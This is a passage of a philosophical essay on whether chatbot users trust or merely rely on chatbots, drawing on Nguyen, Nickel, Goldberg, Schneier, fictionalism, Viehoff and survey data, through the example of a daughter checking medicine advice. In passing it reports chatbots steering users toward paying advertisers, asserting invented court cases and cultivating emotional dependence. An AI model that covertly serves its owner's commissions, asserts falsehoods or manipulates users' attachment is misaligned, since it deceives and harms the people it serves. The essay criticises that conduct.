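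The worry about habit is most serious for simple trust, which a person has whenever she plans to rely on something without looking into it. Nguyen has a partial answer, because a habit need not resist questions. If Kant appeared ten minutes after the church clock struck the hour, a neighbour who relied on him merely out of habit would wonder whether he was late, while one with an unquestioning attitude would assume that the clock was wrong. The second neighbour's attitude is more than habit, though many philosophers would still say that she was only relying on Kant very confidently. Nguyen can agree that she trusted Kant only in the way people trust clocks.

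### The evening she put the leaflets away

During the weeks when the daughter compared every answer with the leaflets, she did not trust the chatbot under any of the three definitions. She was gathering information about it, treating each answer as open to question, and making the decisions herself. But she was already uncertain whether its answers would be right, so the argument from unpredictability cannot explain what changed when she stopped checking them.

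She came to have simple trust in the chatbot on the evening she put the leaflets away, if she planned to keep using it without looking into it further. Whether she also trusted it in Nickel's sense depends on what she entrusted to it. If she let its answer settle what to do about a missed dose, she gave it discretion over her father's health. Manzini and colleagues suggest that people who ask an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to their well-being, as a doctor has a professional duty to be. Nickel requires only the weaker expectation that a service which answers medical questions ought to answer them correctly, while she holds the company responsible if it does not.

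Nguyen defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, which takes more than putting the leaflets away. Suppose a friend mentions having read that chatbots sometimes get medicines wrong. If the daughter goes to find the leaflet, she had only been in the neutral state of non-trust. If she says that her chatbot has always been fine and gives her father the tablet, she has the unquestioning attitude and so trusted the chatbot, whether or not its warmth ever moved her. Her trust could still have been unwise, but it involved no mistaken belief that the chatbot cared.

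### How often users question chatbot answers

An unquestioning attitude is easier to look for than a belief in goodwill, because people who question something often act on their doubts by opening a leaflet, clicking a link or asking the chatbot for its source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for such signs in two large collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

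Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from about 98,000 conversations. A language model then sorted the users' messages into checking (asking "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"), challenging (pointing out an error or offering a correction), and accepting (carrying on without doing either). In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

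Users checked or challenged 28.7% of those answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). The rate varied widely between conversations, and in the top tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This top group included 14% of the conversations that began with a technical problem, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task, perhaps because users can see at once that an answer was wrong when code breaks.

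A user who had just checked an answer checked the next one 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a user who had just accepted one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the turns within each conversation, about four-fifths of that difference remained, because some conversations contained more checking than others. This fits the idea that people bring a more or less questioning attitude to a conversation, and that one doubt does not usually lead to more. But differences in task or chatbot quality could produce the same pattern.

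The answers gave users little to check. A search for phrases that invoke research, experts or another authority flagged 31.9% of them, while only 1.3% contained a web address. After a rough correction for errors in the search, such phrases were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. Some services may have shown sources on screen that are missing from the saved records.

The 71% does not measure trust. Anyone who looked up an answer elsewhere and then carried on counts as accepting. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that nobody replied to, so someone who reads about a missed dose and closes the program does not appear in the figures. People who publish or donate their conversations may not be typical. One person reviewed samples of the labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges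 the model missed.

Even a perfect record of which answers users checked would not distinguish trust in Nguyen's sense from its absence, because users with and without that trust accept answers without checking them. Researchers would have to give people a small reason for doubt, such as a slightly odd figure in an otherwise ordinary answer, and see who looked into it. They would also need to know who had noticed the figure, since anyone who missed it would have had no question to deflect.

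### Reasons to keep questioning

People cannot do without the unquestioning attitude, because they have too little time and attention to recheck everything they depend on. But Nguyen does not recommend it for everything. He calls people technologically gullible if they eagerly build every new device into their lives, and he warns that a complex service can change without its users noticing.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus takes a stricter view of chatbots in *On trusting chatbots*, arguing that people should not give them unquestioning belief at all, because the usual ways of vetting an unfamiliar source work badly on them. One way is to ask whether the source has authority, but Magnus holds that a chatbot has no concern for truth and so cannot be an authority. Another is to notice whether a writer sounds like an expert. People who can talk like a physicist have usually learned some physics,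 whereas a chatbot can reproduce the style without the knowledge.

A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible, which helps her reject absurd answers. But a plausible answer may still be a guess, and Magnus thinks that a chatbot gives no dependable sign of when it is guessing. She can compare several sources, but asking several chatbots adds little, and Magnus wonders why she would ask a chatbot at all if she is going to consult an encyclopedia anyway. One reason is that the chatbot may help her find or understand a page she can then read for herself.

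Magnus took his examples from ChatGPT in 2023, and parts of his argument are out of date. In one example, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that invented court cases were in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many current chatbots can search the web and link to what they find, so users can judge the authority of the linked pages. Researchers can measure how well each chatbot's expressions of doubt match its actual errors, and the results may change with the next version.

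His point about calibration has held up better. To calibrate a source, a person tests it on matters she already knows about, and if it does well she believes it on others. This is sensible with most sources, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where hers did. But ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then completely misdescribe a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers name.

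The daughter checked her chatbot's answers against the leaflets, so she may have tested it only on the questions it was most likely to get right. Manufacturers print the standard facts about a medicine in every box, and many websites carry the same facts, so a language model's training data probably repeats them many times. The data will have included far less about how five particular medicines act together in a frail man of eighty.

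A climber has better grounds for confidence in her rope than a user has for confidence in a chatbot. A rope that held her yesterday will hold the same fall today unless something has damaged it, and she can inspect it for damage. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question or with an update the user never hears about, so a run of good answers supports less confidence in the next one.

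Nguyen's definition applies to each subject separately, so a user can stop questioning a chatbot on some subjects and keep questioning it on others. She could reasonably stop when it rewords a letter to the council, because she can see whether the letter says what she means. She has reason to keep questioning it about whether two tablets are safe together, because she can't see that for herself. Calling the pharmacist would be a better check than asking a second chatbot, which may have learned from the same texts.

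## Trust in the company behind the chatbot, and make-believe trust

Someone who says she trusts a chatbot may really be trusting the company that runs it, just as a climber who trusts her rope may be counting on the people who made it. Some philosophers suggest instead that users treat the chatbot as a fictional character and make believe that it cares about them. On either view, a user's attitude can go beyond reliance without being trust in the chatbot itself.

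### What users can expect of the makers

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks people can have moral expectations about designed things because they can hold the designers accountable. As Nguyen explains Goldberg's view, an owner who feels betrayed when her iPhone fails is directing that feeling at the company that made it.

Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, discusses instruments that give people information, such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer takes part in a social practice whose norms require makers to produce accurate, readable thermometers, so she is entitled to expect that they have done so. This differs from taking a friend's word for the temperature. If the thermometer misleads her because its makers failed to meet that expectation, her belief about the temperature is not justified, however careful she was. If it misleads her because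 of a fault that nobody had a duty to prevent, her belief may be justified even though it is false.

Goldberg adds that users are entitled to hear about any innovation that affects how they use an instrument. By that standard, a company that replaces the model behind a chatbot without telling users may let them down, even if the new model is better.

It is harder to know what else chatbot users can expect. A thermometer has one use, and thermometer-making is a long-established practice. A company might advertise its chatbot as an expert on everything but add a small notice that it makes mistakes. A user who has read only the advertisement will expect more than one who has read the notice, and no settled practice determines which of them is right.

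### Two targets of trust

Manzini and colleagues, who worked at Google when they wrote their paper, discuss the idea that people can trust AI in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or tested it. In their own account, users can trust the chatbot itself as well as its developer, and can expect each to be competent and aligned with their values and interests.

On this account, trust in an assistant is well directed only if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user. This requires developers who have the skill to build such an assistant and whose motives and commitments lead them to align it with users, not only with their own profits.

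A competent assistant may still be badly aligned. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes. The bookings might all go smoothly, but the developers designed the assistant to favour airlines and hotels that had paid for access. In another example, a medical assistant learns from an online forum where people without medical training discuss their health, and it gives convincing but unsafe advice. The developers may have had the best intentions, and Manzini and colleagues present this as accidental misalignment, though it could equally count as incompetence.

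Chatbots often have more than one developer. One company may train the model and another may build the product, so a user who trusts "the company" may not know which company's competence and motives matter most.

### Confidence, and services that seem like friends

People often depend on strangers whose motives they cannot judge. A patient may know nothing about her surgeon's character, but she knows surgeons need qualifications and the law punishes negligence. Manzini and colleagues call this attitude confidence, or "assured reliance", because it rests on outside norms and guarantees rather than on beliefs about the surgeon's motives. Some philosophers think people should prefer confidence to trust when the other party may have competing interests, since guarantees leave them less vulnerable.

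Most chatbot users have never met anyone at the company behind the chatbot, and the company knows far more than they do about what it trained the chatbot to do. Manzini and colleagues want developers to give users evidence about the assistant's design and the company's practices, and want outside bodies to oversee both. They concede that such evidence can only be a sign of trustworthiness, because some uncertainty will remain. Users can also misplace their confidence, for example by assuming that someone has approved a chatbot's medical answers, as regulators approve medicines, when nobody has.

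Schneier draws a similar distinction between interpersonal trust, which depends on morals and reputation, and social trust, which depends mainly on laws and security technologies. Someone who asks a friend to deliver a package across town trusts the friend's intentions, but someone who posts it needs only a reliable service. Social trust is close to confidence, and Schneier does not think it inferior. He argues that a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers is probably safer than an expensive one because the company's systems control what the staff do.

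Schneier worries that people will give chatbots the wrong kind of trust. A chatbot talks like a person, so users will tend to think of it as a friend when it is a service, and companies will encourage the mistake because they profit from it. He calls such services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user while also working for their owners. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether it was the best deal or the hotel paid a commission.

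The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports part of this prediction, since a relationship-seeking manner moved people towards seeing a chatbot as a friend. But correcting this mistake would not remove the danger, because a user who knows she is dealing with a service still can't see who paid for the recommendation. Schneier's remedies would help her too, since he wants governments to regulate the companies and require them to act in users' interests, as doctors and lawyers must do for their clients.

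### Trusting a chatbot while distrusting its maker

Nguyen rejects the idea that trust in a thing is always trust in its maker. A climber who takes an old rope out of a cupboard may have no doubts about the manufacturer, but she still needs to know whether this particular rope is safe after years of falls and rough handling.

Many chatbots store details about a user and adapt to earlier conversations, so two customers of the same company may get quite different answers. Companies also update their chatbots, so anyone who plans to keep using one depends on the company's future decisions, even if she never thinks about them.

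Nguyen also argues that the makers of some technologies no longer fully understand them, so trust in these technologies cannot be just trust in their designers. This argument is weaker than the one about the rope, because patients can trust a drug company whose scientists do not fully understand how a drug works, if the scientists tested it properly.

Surveys suggest that many people who distrust the makers of chatbots still trust the chatbots, which would mean that trust in a chatbot is not only trust in its maker. In a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). The survey covered 1,052 people in 68 countries, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots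 than elected leaders*. People trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

The Collective Intelligence Project's review of its surveys that year, *How the World Lives with AI*, concludes that people trust the tools "while distrusting the companies that build them". However, the organisation's wording of the main result varies. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, which is a different quantity.

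American surveys also find distrust of companies. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly, yet 20% of chatbot users said they used one for medical advice (The Next Web, 2026). A less authoritative survey published by the company Howdy, *Almost Everyone Has Tried AI. But Do Americans Trust AI?*, found a 26-point gap between trust in AI output and trust in AI companies.

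Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that net trust in seven of the ten leading AI brands fell in the United States over the year. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the firm tracked, with most of the distrust in English-speaking developed countries. But a question about a brand cannot separate trust in the chatbot from trust in the company, because someone who says she trusts Gemini may mean the chatbot, Google or both.

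These figures fit the two-target account better than the view that the developer is the only target. They are not conclusive, because most of the comparisons are between different people answering different questions. A user may doubt the industry but trust the company whose chatbot she uses. She may also trust that company to make the chatbot's answers accurate but not to keep her messages private. A better survey would ask each person about one chatbot and the company behind it, and about the same task in both cases.

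The users who saw their companion as the company's victim after an update are a clearer counterexample, because what they felt towards the companion was not trust in the company.

### Make-believe trust

Those users may instead have been taking part in a fiction. According to the philosopher Kendall Walton, people engage with novels and films much as children play games of make-believe. In such a game, an object called a prop determines what the players should imagine. A cup can be a prop that stands for a stethoscope, and the words of a novel are props for imagining its characters. Someone watching a film about deadly snakes feels afraid without believing she is in danger. Walton calls such feelings "quasi-emotions".

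Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies this theory to conversations with chatbots. On many theories of language, words have meaning only if a speaker intends to communicate or follows social conventions, and Mallory holds that chatbots do neither. On these theories, chatbot output is literally meaningless, but users are not confused when they respond to it, because it has a meaning within a game of make-believe. The text the software produces is the prop, and the user imagines a character speaking it.

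Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret a famous story about ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum built to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took such reactions as a sign of "delusional thinking". Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would also have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. It is more likely that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

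Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, makes a similar point about today's users in a 2026 paper, which the university summarises in *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*. People confide in chatbots and grow fond of them, but have few qualms about wiping their memories or switching them off, and do not worry that the chatbots are lonely between conversations. Roberts infers that users make believe that chatbots are trusted companions, while knowing that "little is at stake, morally speaking".

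Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* overstates Roberts's claim by changing "few qualms" to "zero moral guilt". His paper is a philosophical argument, and the goodbyes in Kirk's trial and the grief after updates suggest that some people do have qualms. A lack of guilt suggests that people do not believe the chatbot can suffer, but it does not show that they are pretending, since people also feel no guilt about resetting a calculator.

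Users' own words are better evidence. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user of a chatbot that imitated someone who had died: "I wanted to pretend it was really him." A woman with an AI boyfriend compared the experience to reading romance novels. Another, who had customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, said she did not believe he was real but that his effects on her life were. These are a few chosen cases, and people talking to a journalist or researcher may play down their beliefs to avoid looking foolish. Still, pretence seems to be the right description for some users.

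The make-believe account does not fit everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project found that one person in three believed their AI might be conscious. Someone who takes that possibility seriously is not merely pretending, although thinking an AI might be conscious is far from firmly believing that it is. Whether chatbots have minds is a separate question. Keeling and Street (2026) raise it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* against the view that chatbot characters exist only in users' imaginations. Even if chatbots did have minds, a user could still be pretending, just as a tired actor can pretend to be tired. Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later systems might have intentions.

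Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, treat the same combination of feeling and knowledge as a mistake. They cite research in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. In their view, phrases such as "I'm here for you" give users a false sense that the system cares, even when they know it is artificial.

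One way to tell pretence from this kind of mistake could be to check whether the user can stop. A reader upset by a novel can remind herself that nobody has died and make decisions accordingly. If a user keeps making decisions as though a chatbot cared about her, even after reminding herself that it does not, she is not pretending in the ordinary sense. Her feeling is closer to the fear of an airline passenger who cancels a trip despite knowing that flying is safe.

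### Acting on the words of a fictional character

The main difficulty for fictionalism is that chatbot users act on what they are told, whereas a filmgoer who is afraid of the snakes on screen stays in her seat. Users change their medicines, move their savings and revise their political opinions because of what a chatbot tells them. People do not normally take a tablet on the advice of someone they are only pretending to consult.

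Mallory replies that make-believe can convey real information. If someone says Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. People also speak of asking a calculator a question and getting an answer. They know it does not literally answer, but they rely on the result because its outputs reliably match the correct sums. Mallory calls this prop-oriented make-believe, since its purpose is to learn something from the prop. On his account, a person who reports that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" takes a claim from the make-believe and uses it in real life.

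This explains how someone can act on a chatbot's words without being deluded, but the pretence doesn't make acting on them reasonable. The calculator's owner pretends that it answers her, but she really does rely on its accuracy. Similarly, a chatbot user may pretend that a kind doctor is talking to her, but if she takes the tablet, she really is relying on the answer. She may even have stopped questioning such answers, which Nguyen would call trust.

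Some claims should also stay within the make-believe. Users can safely rely on the time of a film outside the fiction, because it depends on a cinema's schedule, but not on the chatbot's claim to care about them if that is true only in the fiction. If someone moves her savings because "he would never let me lose money", she is no longer just pretending to believe in his concern, because that belief is guiding a real decision. Roberts himself warns that these characters mix the real world with the imaginary one, and that a friendly character may persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

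### Responsibility for harm done through a fiction

Voinea and colleagues reject a defence that a company might offer, that if users know they are dealing with fiction, it is no more to blame for their actions than a novelist is for readers' actions. Their paper's title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. People reported more suicides among young men after the novel was published. The paper responds to recent cases in which users harmed themselves, or planned to harm others, after conversations with chatbots.

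Voinea and colleagues hold people responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Goethe could not see how each reader was reacting, and could not change copies he had already sold. The makers of an online game can watch how people play and send out corrections. AI companies can monitor individual conversations and change how the chatbot responds. A company has less control over each reply than a novelist has over each sentence, because the user helps create the story. But the company keeps control after release, so it has more responsibility for preventing harm.

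Voinea and colleagues argue that even if responsibility is based on monitoring, a company can't escape all responsibility by not looking at its users' conversations, because some dangers are foreseeable without monitoring. For example, users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot designed to be intimate. The argument from continuing control has a gap, however, because a developer can do little about a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

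Chatbot design strengthens the case against the companies. A novel has covers and chapters, which show readers where the story begins and ends. A companion chatbot is always available, in a window that looks like the ones people use to message friends, and it may write, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, because the design weakens the boundary between the story and real life. But the more a fiction leaks, the less accurate it is to describe its users as pretending, so fictionalism is least accurate in the cases where the company is most clearly to blame.

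Voinea and colleagues want companies to remind users that the character is fictional, to limit features that encourage attachment, and to withdraw a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm. They also suggest removing first-person language, though that would also remove useful warnings such as "I'm not sure".

### The company, the character and the tablet

If the daughter put the leaflets away because she thought the company's experts had tested the chatbot on questions about medicines, she was trusting the company. If she assumed that the law required such tests, she had confidence. But she may never have thought about the company, in which case there is little reason to say she trusted it.

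On the two-target account, her weeks of checking gave her some evidence that the chatbot was competent but almost none about the company's interests. Someone who wants reassurance while caring for a sick parent may come back more often to a chatbot that gives it, and a company that profits from frequent use has a reason to let this happen. Goldberg would ask whether she was entitled to expect better from the makers. If so, they are the right target for her complaint about the wrong answer, and she was not justified in believing that answer.

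Fictionalism fits another part of her evenings. After her father had gone to bed, she may have enjoyed imagining that someone kind was keeping her company, and this gave her real comfort. But she really did give her father the tablet. If she did so because the chatbot's answers had matched the leaflets, she was relying on it while also enjoying a fiction about it. She had stopped pretending if she gave it to him because she felt that her companion would never put him at risk.

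## What depends on calling the attitude trust

Two philosophers could agree about everything the daughter thought, felt and did when she gave her father the tablet, and still disagree about whether to call her attitude trust. Viehoff treats this disagreement as a choice about which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, rather than a question about which one they already have. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. Astronomers made a choice of this kind in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Pluto had not changed, but the new definition fitted their best theories of how planets form.

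### Four requirements

Viehoff finds that most philosophers writing about trust accept four requirements, whichever account they favour. A concept of trust should separate trust from mere reliance, help explain what people do, fit the emotions they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust.

Viehoff thinks people need to separate trust from reliance because doing so helps them manage their vulnerability. Suppose a woman's only lift home is with a slightly drunk friend. If she tells herself that she is relying on him but doesn't trust him, she reminds herself to watch the road. Agent-centred accounts draw the distinction where it helps in dealing with people, since a person who learns that someone is counting on him may try harder. Non-agential accounts, such as Nguyen's, draw it where someone stops checking, which is useful to know about a friend, a phone or a bridge. Viehoff sees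 no decisive advantage for either.

Trust should also explain what people do, as when a man lends money because he trusts his cousin. Agent-centred accounts explain cooperation well, because being trusted can motivate people to do what others expect of them. Defenders of the view that trust is an unquestioning attitude reply that people also cooperate by settling on a plan and no longer monitoring each other. Their explanation assumes less about the trusted party, and it also covers how people use tools. It would explain why the daughter stopped opening the medicine boxes, but not why a curt reply might hurt her.

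The emotions people feel when trust fails seem to favour agent-centred accounts, since only an agent can literally betray someone. But Viehoff points out that "betrayal" is too strong a word for many failures of trust between people. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour does not appear, he is slightly annoyed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert may feel something much worse than disappointment, although nobody has wronged her. Viehoff suggests that failures of trust have surprise in common, the sudden reversal of an attitude. This does not help much in choosing between the accounts, because Kant's neighbours would have been surprised if he had slept in, and philosophers disagree about whether they trusted him.

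Distrust is more than the absence of trust. On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to think he has a commitment but decline to rely on him to meet it. This explains why most people neither trust nor distrust their neighbours to cook them dinner. On non-agential accounts, to distrust something is to keep questioning whether it will come through. The accounts differ over people who have to use something they are wary of. An employee who rereads every line of the letters her firm makes her draft with a chatbot distrusts it on a non-agential account. On Hawley's account, Viehoff thinks, a person probably cannot distrust someone to do something while relying on him to do it.

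### Why a shared concept matters more than the right one

Viehoff finds the agent-centred concept more useful for dealings with people and the non-agential one more useful for dealings with technology, so neither is better overall. He concludes that it would not matter which concept people used if everyone used the same one and knew which it was. If a pharmacist then told the daughter that she could trust a chatbot, the daughter would know whether this meant that the chatbot means well or that she can safely stop checking it.

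Problems arise when people mix the two. Viehoff borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a manifest concept, the one people think they are using, and an operative concept, the one their practice follows. Staff at a school might define a "parent" as a biological mother or father, but treat whoever looks after the child as the parent. Similarly, a company could call its chatbot trustworthy, meaning that it has done well in tests, and a customer who would accept that definition if asked could still feel that the chatbot cares about her interests.

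Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought AI agents could be trustworthy were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. Where the confusion does exist, he thinks people could cure it by no longer applying the word "trust" to machines or by learning to mean less by it. He concedes that the second cure may not work, because the word's warm associations could survive any new definition. Everett and colleagues cite linguistics research that gives this worry some support. When people meet a familiar word in an unfamiliar use, they tend to carry over features of its main meaning.

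### What ordinary speech can settle

*Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, found that people think it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon. Everett and colleagues say the preprint also suggests that people believe AI can have good intentions.

That second finding makes it harder to use the first to defend non-agential accounts. Participants may have accepted the sentence because they thought an AI could mean well, in which case they were applying an agent-centred concept, perhaps to something that does not meet its conditions, or they may have meant only that an AI can do its job without supervision, which would be a non-agential concept. Comparing AI with the moon cannot show which they meant, because the moon has neither intentions nor a job. "I trust the thermometer" would be a more useful comparison, since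 a thermometer has a job but no intentions.

People's own definitions of trust suggest that they use both concepts. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans, asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them, without mentioning AI. One respondent gave two meanings, that a person is good and honest and "that something is safe and reliable". Others mentioned only people. Some described accepting advice from "a person or system without superfluous questioning", which is close to Nguyen's definition.

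Joshua Hatherley, who argues against extending trust to medical AI, thinks such evidence settles little. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), he points out that people often say "jealous" when they mean "envious". Jealousy is the fear of losing what one has, and envy is the desire for what someone else has. They are different emotions even if people mix up the words. Hatherley thinks people who speak of trusting an AI system are likewise confusing trust with reliance.

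The comparison shows that a common way of speaking can be mistaken, but not that talk of trusting AI is. Most people would accept the distinction between jealousy and envy once somebody explained it, but philosophers disagree about the distinction between trust and reliance. Usage is better evidence of how people will understand a word than of what trust is. If many people take "trustworthy" to mean well-intentioned, a company that uses it to report test results will mislead them, whichever theory of trust is correct.

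### The case against the word

The most serious practical objection to talk of trusting AI is that it lets companies avoid responsibility. Viehoff quotes Mark Ryan's warning that such talk may "obfuscate responsibility by AI companies". Pepijn Al argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability because the trusted party can respond to it. Animals and institutions may be able to do this, but narrow AI systems, which handle a limited range of tasks, cannot. Al therefore wants people to place their trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible. It is debatable whether a general-purpose chatbot is "narrow" in this sense, but nobody can yet hold one liable for compensation.

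Lewis, Marsh and Pitt accuse some companies of calling their AI trustworthy when they market it, then describing it as beyond its creators' control once it has been released. If the daughter complained about the wrong answer, such a company could tell her that the chatbot had made a mistake, as though it were a careless pharmacist the company employed. That excuse would be poor even if the comparison held, because an employer usually has to answer for a careless pharmacist.

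Everett and colleagues call this shifting of blame "agency laundering" and describe experiments consistent with it. In simulated flight tasks, people who received AI recommendations made more errors, both by acting wrongly and by failing to act, than people who received none. In a simulated drone strike, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had assisted them. But these experiments concern the responsibility of users, not companies, and they tested the effect of AI help, not of the word "trust". People may feel less responsible when a machine is involved, whatever anyone calls the machine.

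Some philosophers direct their criticism at governments and expert committees more than at companies. The European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and many other bodies have adopted the phrase. People expect official experts to choose their words more carefully than advertisers do, yet there is no expert consensus that AI has the honesty or goodwill that "trustworthy" suggests. The public's habit of thinking of AI in human terms does not justify the phrase, because people's beliefs about AI may be inconsistent, and official use of the phrase could entrench the inconsistency. For example, someone might repeat that a chatbot is trustworthy, agree that only an honest speaker is trustworthy, and deny that a chatbot can be honest.

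Describing AI in human terms does not always raise trust, however. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 954 people who read about fictitious AI products and chose which they would trust. They were randomly assigned descriptions with or without human terms. The human terms made no difference to trust overall, although they may have affected some groups differently. The survey tested short product descriptions, not the word "trustworthy" in an official document, so the worry about official language could still be right, but it needs separate evidence.

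Critics of the word "trustworthy" also have to propose a replacement, and "reliable" is too narrow. A program that sorts job applications could consistently reject women and still count as reliable. The Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI include privacy, non-discrimination and accountability, and a system can do its task dependably without meeting any of these three. *Keep Trusting* defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" on similar grounds, arguing that it captures the ethical side of how people design and use AI. A committee could list the requirements without the label, but it would then have no single word for a system that meets them.

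### What people lose if they can only rely

Viehoff defends the broader concept of trust because it leaves room for distrust. If machines can't be objects of trust, they can't be objects of distrust either, and a person with misgivings about one can only decline to rely on it. Often she can't do that, for example when her bank answers every enquiry through a chatbot. Viehoff thinks people in her position benefit from being able to feel and express distrust, along with the anger and resentment that often come with it, because the technology is hard to understand and belongs to large companies whose aims may differ from theirs. He considers this benefit more important at present than the risk that the word "trust" will make people gullible, though he admits that this is partly an empirical question and hard to predict.

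The word "distrust" seems hard to give up. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) grants that strong "genuine trust" in a machine appears nonsensical, yet its title calls distrust of AI systems healthy.

An emotion can be useful even when its object does not merit it, and Viehoff thinks this may be true of distrust of machines. He does not claim that resenting a chatbot is fitting. He also draws on what philosophers call therapeutic trust, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house for a weekend, unsure that he will behave but hoping that their trust will make him more responsible. Viehoff suggests that publicly trusting or distrusting a product could similarly affect its designers, who would learn that people hold it to moral as well as technical standards. This works only if the word "trust" keeps some of its moral force, so he sees some reason to prefer a moderate account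 such as Nickel's, on which people can trust a machine but blame its designers.

A critic can answer that the bank's customer should distrust the bank. The bank chose the chatbot, can replace it and, unlike the chatbot, might be embarrassed by her resentment. Anger at a chatbot may even protect the company, as misplaced trust can, if customers blame the chatbot and never complain to the manager. Viehoff's argument is stronger when a user doesn't know whom else to distrust. She may not know who trained the model behind a service, for example, but she can still know that she should not take its answers on faith.

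Another, simpler reason to use the word "trust" is that "reliance" leaves out the change that mattered most. The daughter relied on the chatbot both on the evenings when she read the leaflets and on the later evenings when she did not, but her father was in much more danger on the later ones. "Unchecked reliance" would describe that change, but not any hope she had that the chatbot was on her side, or the private fears she told it because of that hope. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes users who know that an AI is not a full moral agent but experience the relationship as one of trust, and such users are exposed in ways that a measure of accuracy would miss.

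### What each choice implies in practice

If users only rely on chatbots, they mainly need accurate information about how reliable the chatbots are. A developer could publish how often its chatbot errs on different subjects and train it to express doubt where it is likely to be wrong. The daughter would then have learned that its answers were usually right about single medicines but much less often right about combinations. She could have skipped the leaflets when asking about one medicine and rung the pharmacist about combinations.

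Information may not be enough if a user has an unquestioning attitude, because someone who has stopped asking whether an answer is right will not look up an error rate. The remedy would have to reach her while she is using the chatbot. The compulsory verification button in Liao and Sundar's experiment did this, and a rule requiring chatbots to tell users to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines could do it too. Such interruptions are a nuisance, and people may learn to click through them, so it would make sense to keep them for questions where a mistake could do real harm.

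If trust includes a feeling that the other party means well, error rates don't address that feeling, because they measure how often the chatbot is correct, not whether it cares about the daughter's father. A notice could state plainly that it doesn't care, but if Jones was right that such feelings can survive contrary beliefs, the notice might change what the daughter says about the chatbot without changing how she feels. Developers would then have to change the design that produces the feeling. For instance, they could stop a medical chatbot from saying that it worries about the user, or limit how strongly a general-purpose one encourages users to form a relationship with it.

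Developers might also owe users something like loyalty, the duty to act in users' interests that Schneier wants the law to impose. Accuracy alone does not satisfy this duty. Suppose a chatbot recommends a pill organiser and describes it correctly, but does not mention an equally good one at half the price because the chatbot's owner earns a commission on the first. A user who only wanted a reliable catalogue has little to complain about, since everything the chatbot said was true, but a user who had been encouraged to think of it as her ally has a stronger complaint.

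Being trusted does not by itself create a duty, however. If a woman on a train silently trusts the man opposite to watch her bag while she sleeps, he owes her very little, but he owes her more if he has smiled and told her he will keep an eye on it. By the same reasoning, a developer has a duty to users because it invited them to depend on its chatbot, through features such as warm reassurance. The invitation creates that duty even if, as an agent-centred philosopher would insist, the users' dependence was not trust.

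Several of these measures could therefore be adopted before philosophers agree on whether users trust chatbots or only rely on them. In the steering trial, making the chatbot seek a relationship with users did not make it more helpful, and training other models for warmth made them less accurate. Either result is a reason to consider limits on warmth in medical chatbots, whatever we call the users' attitude. The choice between trust and reliance matters more for deciding whether a remedy has worked. A regulator who thinks users only rely on a chatbot would check whether they use it more on subjects where it is accurate. A regulator who thinks they trust it would also ask what they believe or feel about its intentions.

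### Chatbots as salespeople

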